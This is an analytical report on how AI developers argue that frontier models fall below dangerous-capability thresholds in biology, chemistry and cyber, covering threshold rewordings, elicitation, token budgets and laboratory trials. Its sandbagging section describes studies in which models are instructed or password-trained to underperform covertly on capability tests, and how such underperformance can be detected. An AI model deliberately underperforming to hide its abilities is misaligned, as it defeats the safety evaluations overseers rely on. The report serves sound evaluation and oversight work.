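Anthropic answers that time-limited tests designed to bring out one skill miss what goes wrong in longer, messier work. It considers these tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision, and gives more weight to four weaknesses it calls disqualifying.

It had already found two of these in Mythos 5. The model has few original ideas and tends to settle on the same design whatever the prompt. It also has poor strategic judgement, because it accepts the user's framing, plays down obstacles until somebody challenges it, and overlooks how errors build up over a long project. Red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 revealed two more. The model sometimes misreports findings from the scientific literature, though it almost never invents a citation now. It is also badly calibrated: it presents guesses as firm estimates and makes plans that ignore the limits it has been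 given.

The argument has a stated subclaim, that the model has these weaknesses, and a largely unstated warrant, that no model with them could stand in for a world-leading specialist. The subclaim is well supported, because several groups noticed the same problems. The warrant is harder to accept, because the threshold describes a team *using* the model. Anthropic says that people with subject knowledge catch more of the model's errors, and the team in the policy has members with recent PhDs. Anthropic also reports that better prompting and software reduce the problems somewhat, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort".

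Most of the argument therefore rests on the model's shortage of ideas. Participants in the tabletop exercise said that the model did not supply ideas they lacked, yet a generalist using it was graded the most innovative. If people without specialist training can provide the originality themselves, the model's lack of it may not matter much. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a defensive plan for crops needs less originality than a new weapon, but that reply isn't in the card, so a reconstructor who includes it should mark it as their own addition.

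Early in the chapter, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it explains that the experts red-teamed an earlier version, trained to be helpful without the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. If so, the red-teaming makes the verdict look better supported than it is, because the verdict depends on those weaknesses. Anthropic says that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final model, but admits that the issue modestly lowers its confidence.

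Even so, the verdict is probably true. Experienced people looked hard for world-leading expertise in the model and didn't find it, and the errors they describe would be damaging in a project where results are difficult to check. But the card contains no argument that a well-funded team could not work around the model's serious weaknesses.

### The rewording of May 2026

Anthropic added the first version of this threshold in March 2025, for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The February 2026 rewrite removed the requirement that the actors be states. Version 3.3 of the policy changed the wording again in May 2026. The table compares Anthropic's April text with the text it used for Mythos 5.1.

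| | April 2026 | Since May 2026 | Inability is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Easier to show |
| Scope | Help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Accomplish the work end to end | Easier to show |
| Users | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with recent PhDs | Unclear: more money, perhaps less expertise |
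| Harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Harder to show |
| Baseline | Not stated | The best AI of 2023 | Harder to show |

Anthropic has described the change in different ways. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section headed "Updated threshold". But in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the new policy, it called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and added that the arguments in earlier cards would still work. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, preserves the passage and notes that Anthropic made this judgement on its own.

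Anthropic is right that the old arguments carry over on the model's contribution, because a model that can't significantly help a team can't replace its most valuable member. They don't necessarily carry over on the level of harm. An old argument might have shown only that a model couldn't help with weapons far worse than COVID-19, and that model might still be able to help with something as bad as COVID-19. This may not matter much in practice, because the evidence in the Mythos 5.1 card doesn't distinguish between levels of harm.

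More importantly, the change let Anthropic make an argument that would not have worked under the old wording. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5, the first Mythos model it assessed after the change, can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to what the April threshold described. Under that text, Anthropic could have kept its verdict only by arguing that the uplift did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the new text, it could acknowledge the uplift and still place the model below CB-2. The same applies to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic expects to be about as useful as Mythos 5 and faster.

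None of this makes the new wording a worse standard. "Significantly help" is so vague that a good library might satisfy it, while "functionally substitute" refers to a particular obstacle, and testers can look for signs that a model removes it. Anthropic also widened the threshold by lowering the level of harm. But the change determines how one describes the company's most capable models, so it is more than a clarification, and the verdicts before and after it don't form a single series.

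A mistaken verdict would matter less in practice than it might, because Anthropic has already taken one of the steps it plans for a model that reaches CB-2. Those steps are to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to harm and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic widened the protections for Mythos 5 and kept them for Mythos 5.1, while maintaining that neither model crossed the threshold.

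Protections can fail, though, which is one reason it matters what a model can do without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors. When Anthropic searched the chats, a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

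### Outside reviews

A group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model is unlikely to cross CB-2. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached its verdict, which depends heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, including the three in chemistry. The reviewers wanted more experts and new automated tests, having found none for CB-2 more recent than May 2026. They also suspected that the model's computing budget on Dyno's design task was too small to show its full ability.

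The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the verdict itself, although outsiders helped run and grade some of the tests. For the risks of autonomous AI, by contrast, the company gave outside testers a near-final version of the model. The reviewers thought that a verdict based on subjective evidence and held with reduced confidence needed outside assessment more than most.

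They pointed to a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of how this could work. The assessor sees the unpublished data behind a conclusion, asks follow-up questions and then says publicly how much risk it thinks there is. This would suit biology, because much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. SecureBio also helped to develop several of Anthropic's CB-1 tests, so it understands the evidence but is not fully independent of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not, and thought that it should next time.

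### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents it as an improvement in areas such as reasoning and coding. The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The new tabletop results are mixed, as the earlier ones were. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, while the corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, a team of subject experts submitted the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a tendency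 to overestimate how new an idea was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but described such decisions as made by collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. He also compared the run of modest improvements to slowly boiling a frog, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

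His question exposes the opposite problem from a cut-off replacing the threshold. For CB-2, no cut-off or combination of cut-offs decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will. This protects Anthropic from mistaking a score for a real ability, but it also means that outsiders, and perhaps Anthropic itself, can't say in advance which result would count as crossing. When generalists nearly matched specialists, Anthropic treated this as one consideration among several, and it could have done the same if the generalists had clearly outperformed the specialists.

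### Warning levels between the thresholds

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. It starts from an imbalance in the evidence. A developer can say that a model doesn't cross CB-2 by pointing to one part of the process that is missing or uncertain, but to say that it does, the developer needs signs that the model could help with the entire process, which nobody can safely test. Developers acting in good faith will therefore lean towards "not crossed". Anthropic's extra safeguards for Mythos 5 softened the effects of this tendency, but no rule required Anthropic to add them.

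Each warning level would concern a single bottleneck and use something developers can measure, such as how long a task takes people with the model's help or how often a human has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers stronger protection. Partial evidence would then count towards caution, and the developer would have to justify not acting.

Such a level could use a figure like the rise from 8.4 to 15 working days. If Anthropic had set the level at ten days beforehand, for example, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered a response, and no one would have had to decide whether it could replace a world-leading specialist. Google DeepMind's tracked levels already work similarly in some domains, and Anthropic's policy raises the possibility of earlier, more measurable thresholds for automated AI research.

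Somebody would still have to choose the bottlenecks and the numbers, and a developer could set the numbers high enough that its models were unlikely to reach them. A warning level also wouldn't settle whether a model had reached CB-2. Graders' estimates of working days are rough, and a developer would have an interest in low estimates if it had tied expensive safeguards to them. The proposal would therefore work best if outsiders did the grading.

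## Testing the step from test results to inability

Even when a developer has read its threshold correctly and chosen sensible tests, a low score supports a verdict of inability only if two further inferences hold. The first is that a model that failed the test cannot do the task, and the second is that a model that cannot do the task cannot cause the harm. Published verdicts often leave both unstated.

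In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, objected to both. He argued that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their claims of safety. He said the companies got less out of their models than real users could, so a model's failure on a test might not reveal a real limit. He also said they seldom explained why results that often looked strong should reassure anyone. In a comment under the post he doubted that test results would much affect what companies did. But in August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on Astra partly because of its test results.

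### Tools and scaffolding

A language model on its own only produces text. Scaffolding is the software that lets it run commands, read the results and try something else. If testers leave out useful tools or scaffolding, a poor result may reflect their set-up more than the model's ability.

Stein-Perlman's most striking example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically difficult. Each model received the source code of a program and had to reply with a single input that would break it. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

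Human security researchers work by trial and error, so Glazunov and Brand gave the models a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. On one group of tests, which involve feeding a program more data than it has room for, the top score rose from Meta's 0.05 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand also varied the number of attempts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of extra tries from that of the new set-up:

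| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

For the two larger models, tools made far more difference than extra attempts. The smallest, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was held back by Meta's prompt, which never mentioned that the program had a weakness to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the model's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

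Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could matter much to security researchers. Stein-Perlman agreed that the models were not dangerous, but called Meta's reasoning "totally wrong". Meta had reached a true conclusion through a broken step. (Scores can err in the other direction too. A second group of tests had an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score there fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it.)

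In another of his examples, two testers got different scores from the same model. RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, scored so that 0 is the solution the model starts from and 1 is an expert's. On four of these tasks, Anthropic measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and its predecessor at 0.21. METR had earlier measured that same predecessor at 0.51. The gap between the testers was about ten times the gap between the models. Anthropic wrote that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. Those differences may explain the whole gap, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from infrastructure, how much from the way each organisation calculated its scores, and how much from weaker elicitation at Anthropic.

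### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail a single-attempt test 90% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Testers can use the same arithmetic to work backwards from a result to the highest true success rate, *p*, compatible with it. If a model fails all ten attempts, they solve (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 for 95% confidence, which gives a *p* of about 26%. At any higher rate, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. For larger numbers of attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

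| Attempts | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate succeeds at least once | Highest success rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 6% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 3% |

A model whose true success rate was 26% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts. Zero successes in ten attempts is therefore weak evidence that a determined user who keeps trying would fail.

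Averages over many tasks have a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 software problems that would each take a person more than an hour. The model solved an average of 9.65 per run, or 23%, against a cut-off of 50%. A model could get this average by solving the same ten or so problems nearly every time and never solving the rest. Another model could get the same average with a 23% chance on every problem and, given ten tries at each, would solve about 39 of the 42. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that somebody could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Under that rule, the first model would still fall well short of the 50% cut-off, while the second would easily exceed it.

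Google DeepMind's results on RE-Bench show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. The company first reported an average of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Stein-Perlman, and then recalculated it by METR's method, which credits the model with several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new figure for the same model as 0.73. Yet the updated card still puts the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" and cites its poor median result in support of the verdict. In the later report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google added that the model's best attempts beat the best expert solutions on two tasks. The median describes a typical single attempt, but a laboratory that can run many attempts and keep the best one has more reason to care about the best result.

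Whether repeated attempts should count depends on how much a failure sets the user back and whether the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can keep trying all night and will know at once when the program crashes. Someone growing cells may lose a week with each mistake. A developer that reports only single-attempt results should therefore explain why the person in its risk model would get only one attempt.

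### Token budgets

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. A model that reaches the cap fails, whether or not it was making progress.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much token caps lower models' test scores. The researchers, mostly at the AI Security Institute (AISI), ran up to a dozen models on seven sets of tests with very large token budgets. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems. On two sets of software tasks, where testers already allow many tokens, going beyond the usual maximum added about one point or less, and on medical questions it made almost no difference. On hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they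 reached the cap of 50 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so a cap that was harmless two years ago may now hide substantial capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the longest hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time would take a skilled person about two hours when the models have 2.5 million tokens, and about fourteen hours when they have 50 million. AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most like a real attack. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

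Developers can't easily justify small token budgets by saying that attackers couldn't afford larger ones. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks required between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve.

Extra computing power seems to help most where a model can check its own work. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to difficult academic questions, scores rose by 25 points if the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 if they weren't. An attacker gets this kind of feedback from the target computer, while a novice asking about a laboratory procedure mostly has to wait for the result of the experiment. A small computing budget therefore weakens a cyber verdict more than it weakens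 a biology verdict that depends on knowledge questions, though the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 raised the same worry about a computational biology task.

The best check is a graph of the score against the token budget. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If it flattened well before the limit, more tokens would probably not have helped, although better tools still might have.

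Failing that, a developer can report a result together with its conditions. AISI once wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resembled those in AISI's collection. Every qualification in that statement affects its meaning. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it, a claim about capability that omits how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed the biology and chemistry testing in three reports from spring 2025 and found that none of the developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, listed these conditions in enough detail.

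### What developers say about elicitation

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism in principle. In a passage of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it promises to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. It also says it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

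This is candid, but a verdict of inability needs an upper bound on what the model can do. If a model scored 40% and the cut-off is 60%, the developer still has to argue that better elicitation would not add 20 points. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, so a reader should look for where it does so in each verdict.

A wide margin between the score and the danger level would strengthen the step from test results to inability. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide such a margin, but the company designed it to cover progress between one round of tests and the next. If it also has to cover weak elicitation, less of it is left for that progress, and the Meta and RE-Bench examples both show that elicitation alone can use up a large margin.

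Anthropic addressed this question for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by describing what it did. It studied the model's failures, rewrote prompts to address them, supplied tools and, where it could, used a version without the usual safety training. These are the right steps, but an outsider can't judge how well Anthropic carried them out without a comparison, such as another tester's score on the same tasks. The only comparison available reflected poorly on its work.

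### Sandbagging

All of this assumes that the model is trying. A model that fails on purpose can keep failing however many attempts it gets, so the table of attempts doesn't apply to it and a larger budget won't help. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that the model did not sandbag. Evidence for this premise is hard to get because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) explains, sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability, and the testers may not know what that ability is.

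One solution is to give a model similar questions under different conditions. In an experiment in *Propensities Please*, researchers instructed models to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous capabilities. They then asked some questions without comment and others with a warning that one more correct answer would lead to the removal of the model's capacity for sabotage. Doing worse after the warning shows that a model is underperforming deliberately. But a model that suspected every question was a test could do equally badly with and without the warning.

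Another method comes from psychologists, who use it to detect patients faking an impairment. On questions with four options, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. Anyone who scores far below that must know the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of this idea on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always chose the second option would score about 25%, the same as someone guessing. Larger models might behave differently, but a score at the level of chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. The method doesn't work for most hacking tests, because a guesser already gets zero, the lowest possible score.

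Developers mostly look for signs of sandbagging in transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar behaviour. People then reviewed the 20 most suspicious, all from tests of AI research, and Anthropic reported no sandbagging. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't thinking aloud about failing on purpose, but weaker evidence that it wasn't making plausible mistakes on purpose without saying so.

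A clean result is stronger evidence the more often the method catches models that are sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a way to measure this. One team trains models to underperform on certain tests unless they receive a password, and another team, which doesn't know which models these are, tries to identify them. A developer that cites a detection method could also report how it performed in such a game. Training a model on correct answers, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, is a more direct check because it can bring out ability that the model has withheld.

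### Necessary proxies

Even if a model really cannot do the proxy task, this rules out the harm only if the task is necessary to cause it. Otherwise the model may still cause the harm another way, as a burglar who can't pick locks may break a window.

Google applied this test carefully in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had a set of capture-the-flag challenges and two cyber thresholds, one for models that could automate whole attacks and one for models that could greatly help human attackers. Google reasoned that poor results could rule out full automation, because a model working alone would need the skills tested. It also reasoned that a model with poor results might still save people time on stages of an attack that the challenges didn't cover. For the second threshold, it therefore used another 50 challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

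Whether a task is necessary depends on who is using the model. An expert may supply the skill that the model lacks, or ordinary software may do that part of the work. The user may also reach the same goal by a method that doesn't involve the task. A reconstructor can test a proxy by imagining a capable user who has every tool except the skill in question, and asking whether that user could still reach the goal.

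Developers face a trade-off because the tests most likely to measure a necessary capability are often the first to saturate. Basic knowledge of biology is almost certainly necessary for help with a biological weapon, but models acquired it long ago, so tests of it no longer rule anything out. Models will fail for longer at producing a complete and correct plan for a weapon, but a model could give valuable help without being able to do that.

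### When the score is high

Google described the knowledge in its multiple-choice biology questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A developer can therefore argue from a low score that a model is incapable of giving that help, because it lacks knowledge the harm requires. If the model scores well, the fact that this knowledge isn't sufficient explains why the score doesn't prove the model dangerous, but doesn't by itself support a verdict of inability.

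To complete the argument, the developer has to name something else the harm requires and show that people using the model would still lack it. This takes new evidence. The model has already passed the original test, so repeating it more carefully would not help.

Anthropic was in this position with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored above the human baseline on a set of virology questions. Anthropic thought that what was still missing was partly tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing laboratory work. But it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge, and noted that some experts thought the barrier "might be overstated".

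Anthropic also ran two trials in which people had 12 hours to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score rose from 24% to 50% with the model's help in one group and from 27% to 57% in the other. Anthropic calculated an uplift of about 2.1 times, below the 2.8 it considered acceptable, and every plan still contained critical mistakes. Such trials are better evidence than a quiz because they measure what people achieve. But writing a plan requires no laboratory skill, so the trials could not show whether a lack of tacit knowledge would stop anyone. Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker proxies than real-world ones.

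A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post made a similar defense of high cut-off scores. He argued that existing tests don't require the long-term memory or continuous learning that real work does, so a model could do very well on them and still be of limited use. He may be right, but a developer that relies on this argument needs to test models on long projects and repeat the test as models improve.

### A trial in a real laboratory

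The best public example of the evidence needed is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, but only a random half could use language models. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

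The participants used a harmless virus and worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, which was completion of the three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production).

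Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but they produced no detectable increase in the main outcome.

Other results were more favourable to the models. Among participants with access to the models, 69% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of those without, though chance could explain the difference. Participants with access were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

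### How far the trial carries

A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one, just as a model that fails ten times may still be able to succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to complete the central tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

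A 1.4-fold improvement on one task could also compound over a long project. If the same improvement applied independently at each of five necessary steps, the chance of completing all five would be more than five times as high. The trial shows no sign of such compounding, since the pooled analysis estimated only a 1.3-fold improvement for the three central tasks together, but that estimate is uncertain too.

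The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA work. It could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a model would help with a complete weapons project, since a model might be of little help in buying equipment or might be most useful there.

The trial shows that models can beat experts on written biology tests without making novices much more likely to finish difficult laboratory work. The developer of a later model can still cite it as a reason not to treat scores like those of mid-2025 as proof of danger. But nobody in the trial used a model released in late 2026, so the trial isn't evidence that such a model gives only modest help.

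Some obstacles that Hong and colleagues observed look temporary. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and 40% of participants with access to them never uploaded an image for advice. Better models and more practised users could remove both problems. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

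The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement of AISI's findings, already describes AI systems as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. This needn't contradict the trial, since people can get help with some procedures and still fail at a long sequence of them. But it means that a developer relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier needs a new trial with its current model, or at least evidence that the particular obstacle remains.

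### Questions to ask of any result

1. What tools, scaffolding and instructions did the model have, and would a serious user have had better ones?
2. How many attempts did it get, and does the score describe its average or its best? If it never succeeded, what success rate could the testers have missed?
3. Was the score still rising when the model ran out of tokens?
4. Has anyone else tested the same model on the same tasks, and did they get a similar score?
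5. What would the testers have seen if the model had been sandbagging?
6. If the score is low, could a capable person with other tools cause the harm without this skill?
7. If the score is high, what else does the harm require, and who has tested whether people using *this* model still lack it?

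## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ratings

OpenAI has apparently rated its models against the same published thresholds since April 2025. In that time, its most capable released model has gone from below High in all three categories to at least High in each, so a reader can follow one company's reasoning as its models approach and pass a threshold.

### How OpenAI makes a rating

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI rates models only in its Tracked Categories. To qualify, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies five other areas, including sandbagging and the ability to act for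 long periods without human direction, but does not rate models in them.

OpenAI first runs each model through automated tests with cut-off scores fixed in advance. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory trial. The group sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can also act without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

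OpenAI connects scores to ratings only loosely. If no score reaches its cut-off, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold. If some do, OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A model can therefore reach several cut-offs and still be rated below High, and outsiders can't work out the rating from the scores. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, although it may summarise or redact it, so readers can fairly expect a system card to contain more than a list of results.

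### What changed in April 2025

The 2023 framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI rated each model both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower. A Medium rating could therefore mean that the model lacked a capability or that it had learned to refuse. OpenAI now calls it a "flawed approach" to repeat the capability tests on a safeguarded model. Since April 2025 it has rated capability by itself and assessed safeguards in a separate report, which makes it much easier to recognise when OpenAI is claiming that a model lacks a capability.

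OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, counters that the lower levels helped people think about how capable different models were. Without them, "below High" covers both a model with no relevant ability and one almost at the threshold.

OpenAI also changed the framework's categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI removed persuasion because it decided that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for research. It also split the older Model Autonomy category and kept ratings only for self-improvement.

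The April 2025 version of the framework appears to be the latest. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the definition of Critical that it applied to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities in September matches the April 2025 text. This is slightly surprising, because OpenAI said in that text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it described its safeguards for Astra in a post and a system card.

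### The wording of the thresholds

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that enables them to create known threats. The comparison is with the tools of 2021. | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, once connected to equipment, can carry out "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a regulated or new biological threat by itself. |
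| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do this by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation. | Without human help, the model can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. |
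| AI self-improvement | The model helps OpenAI as much as if each of its researchers had gained "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. | The model can fully automate AI research. The signs are "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. |

(A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack.)

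A verdict of inability is harder to support when a threshold offers two routes joined by "or", because the developer has to show that the model fails on both, whereas one failure is enough when the elements are joined by "and". All three Critical thresholds and the High threshold for cybersecurity offer two routes joined by "or".

### Biology: o3 "on the cusp"

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. The ability to give such help would have put o3 at High, so OpenAI was judging that the model was still below that level.

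OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. According to AI Lab Watch, o3 did well on one, which OpenAI said was reaching saturation, and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it got from these results to its verdict, or name a result that would have changed it. The argument must look something like this:

1. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. (stated)
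2. o3 performs at or above expert level on three written tests and does well on a fourth. (stated)
3. A model can do this well and still not help novices meaningfully, because creating a threat also requires something the tests do not measure. (supplied)
4. Novices using o3 would still lack it. (supplied)
5. Therefore, o3 is below High. (stated)

The only published evidence is in premise 2, and it counts against the verdict. All the support for the verdict comes from the two premises that OpenAI didn't write.

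The phrase "on the cusp" makes the gap more serious. If o3 was only just below the threshold, slightly better prompts or tools might have pushed it over, and OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. A verdict this close to the threshold requires precise measurement, and OpenAI gave no reason to think its measurement was precise.

OpenAI's best defence is that it knew more than it published. The Safety Advisory Group can consider red-teaming, expert opinion and laboratory studies, and some of this material is too dangerous to release. OpenAI has since supplied something like premise 3 as well, suggesting in the GPT-6 Astra system card that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". But o3 had matched or beaten experts on written troubleshooting questions, so OpenAI would still have to explain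 why written advice at that level wouldn't help someone in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues detected no benefit to novices on the main outcome of their laboratory trial. This offers some support for premise 4, so the verdict on o3 may have been true. But OpenAI couldn't have relied on that trial in April 2025, because its results came out in 2026.

### From "below High" to "treated as High"

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. By the time it released Astra in September 2026, it had stopped arguing that its leading models were below the threshold and, as a precaution, was treating them as High.

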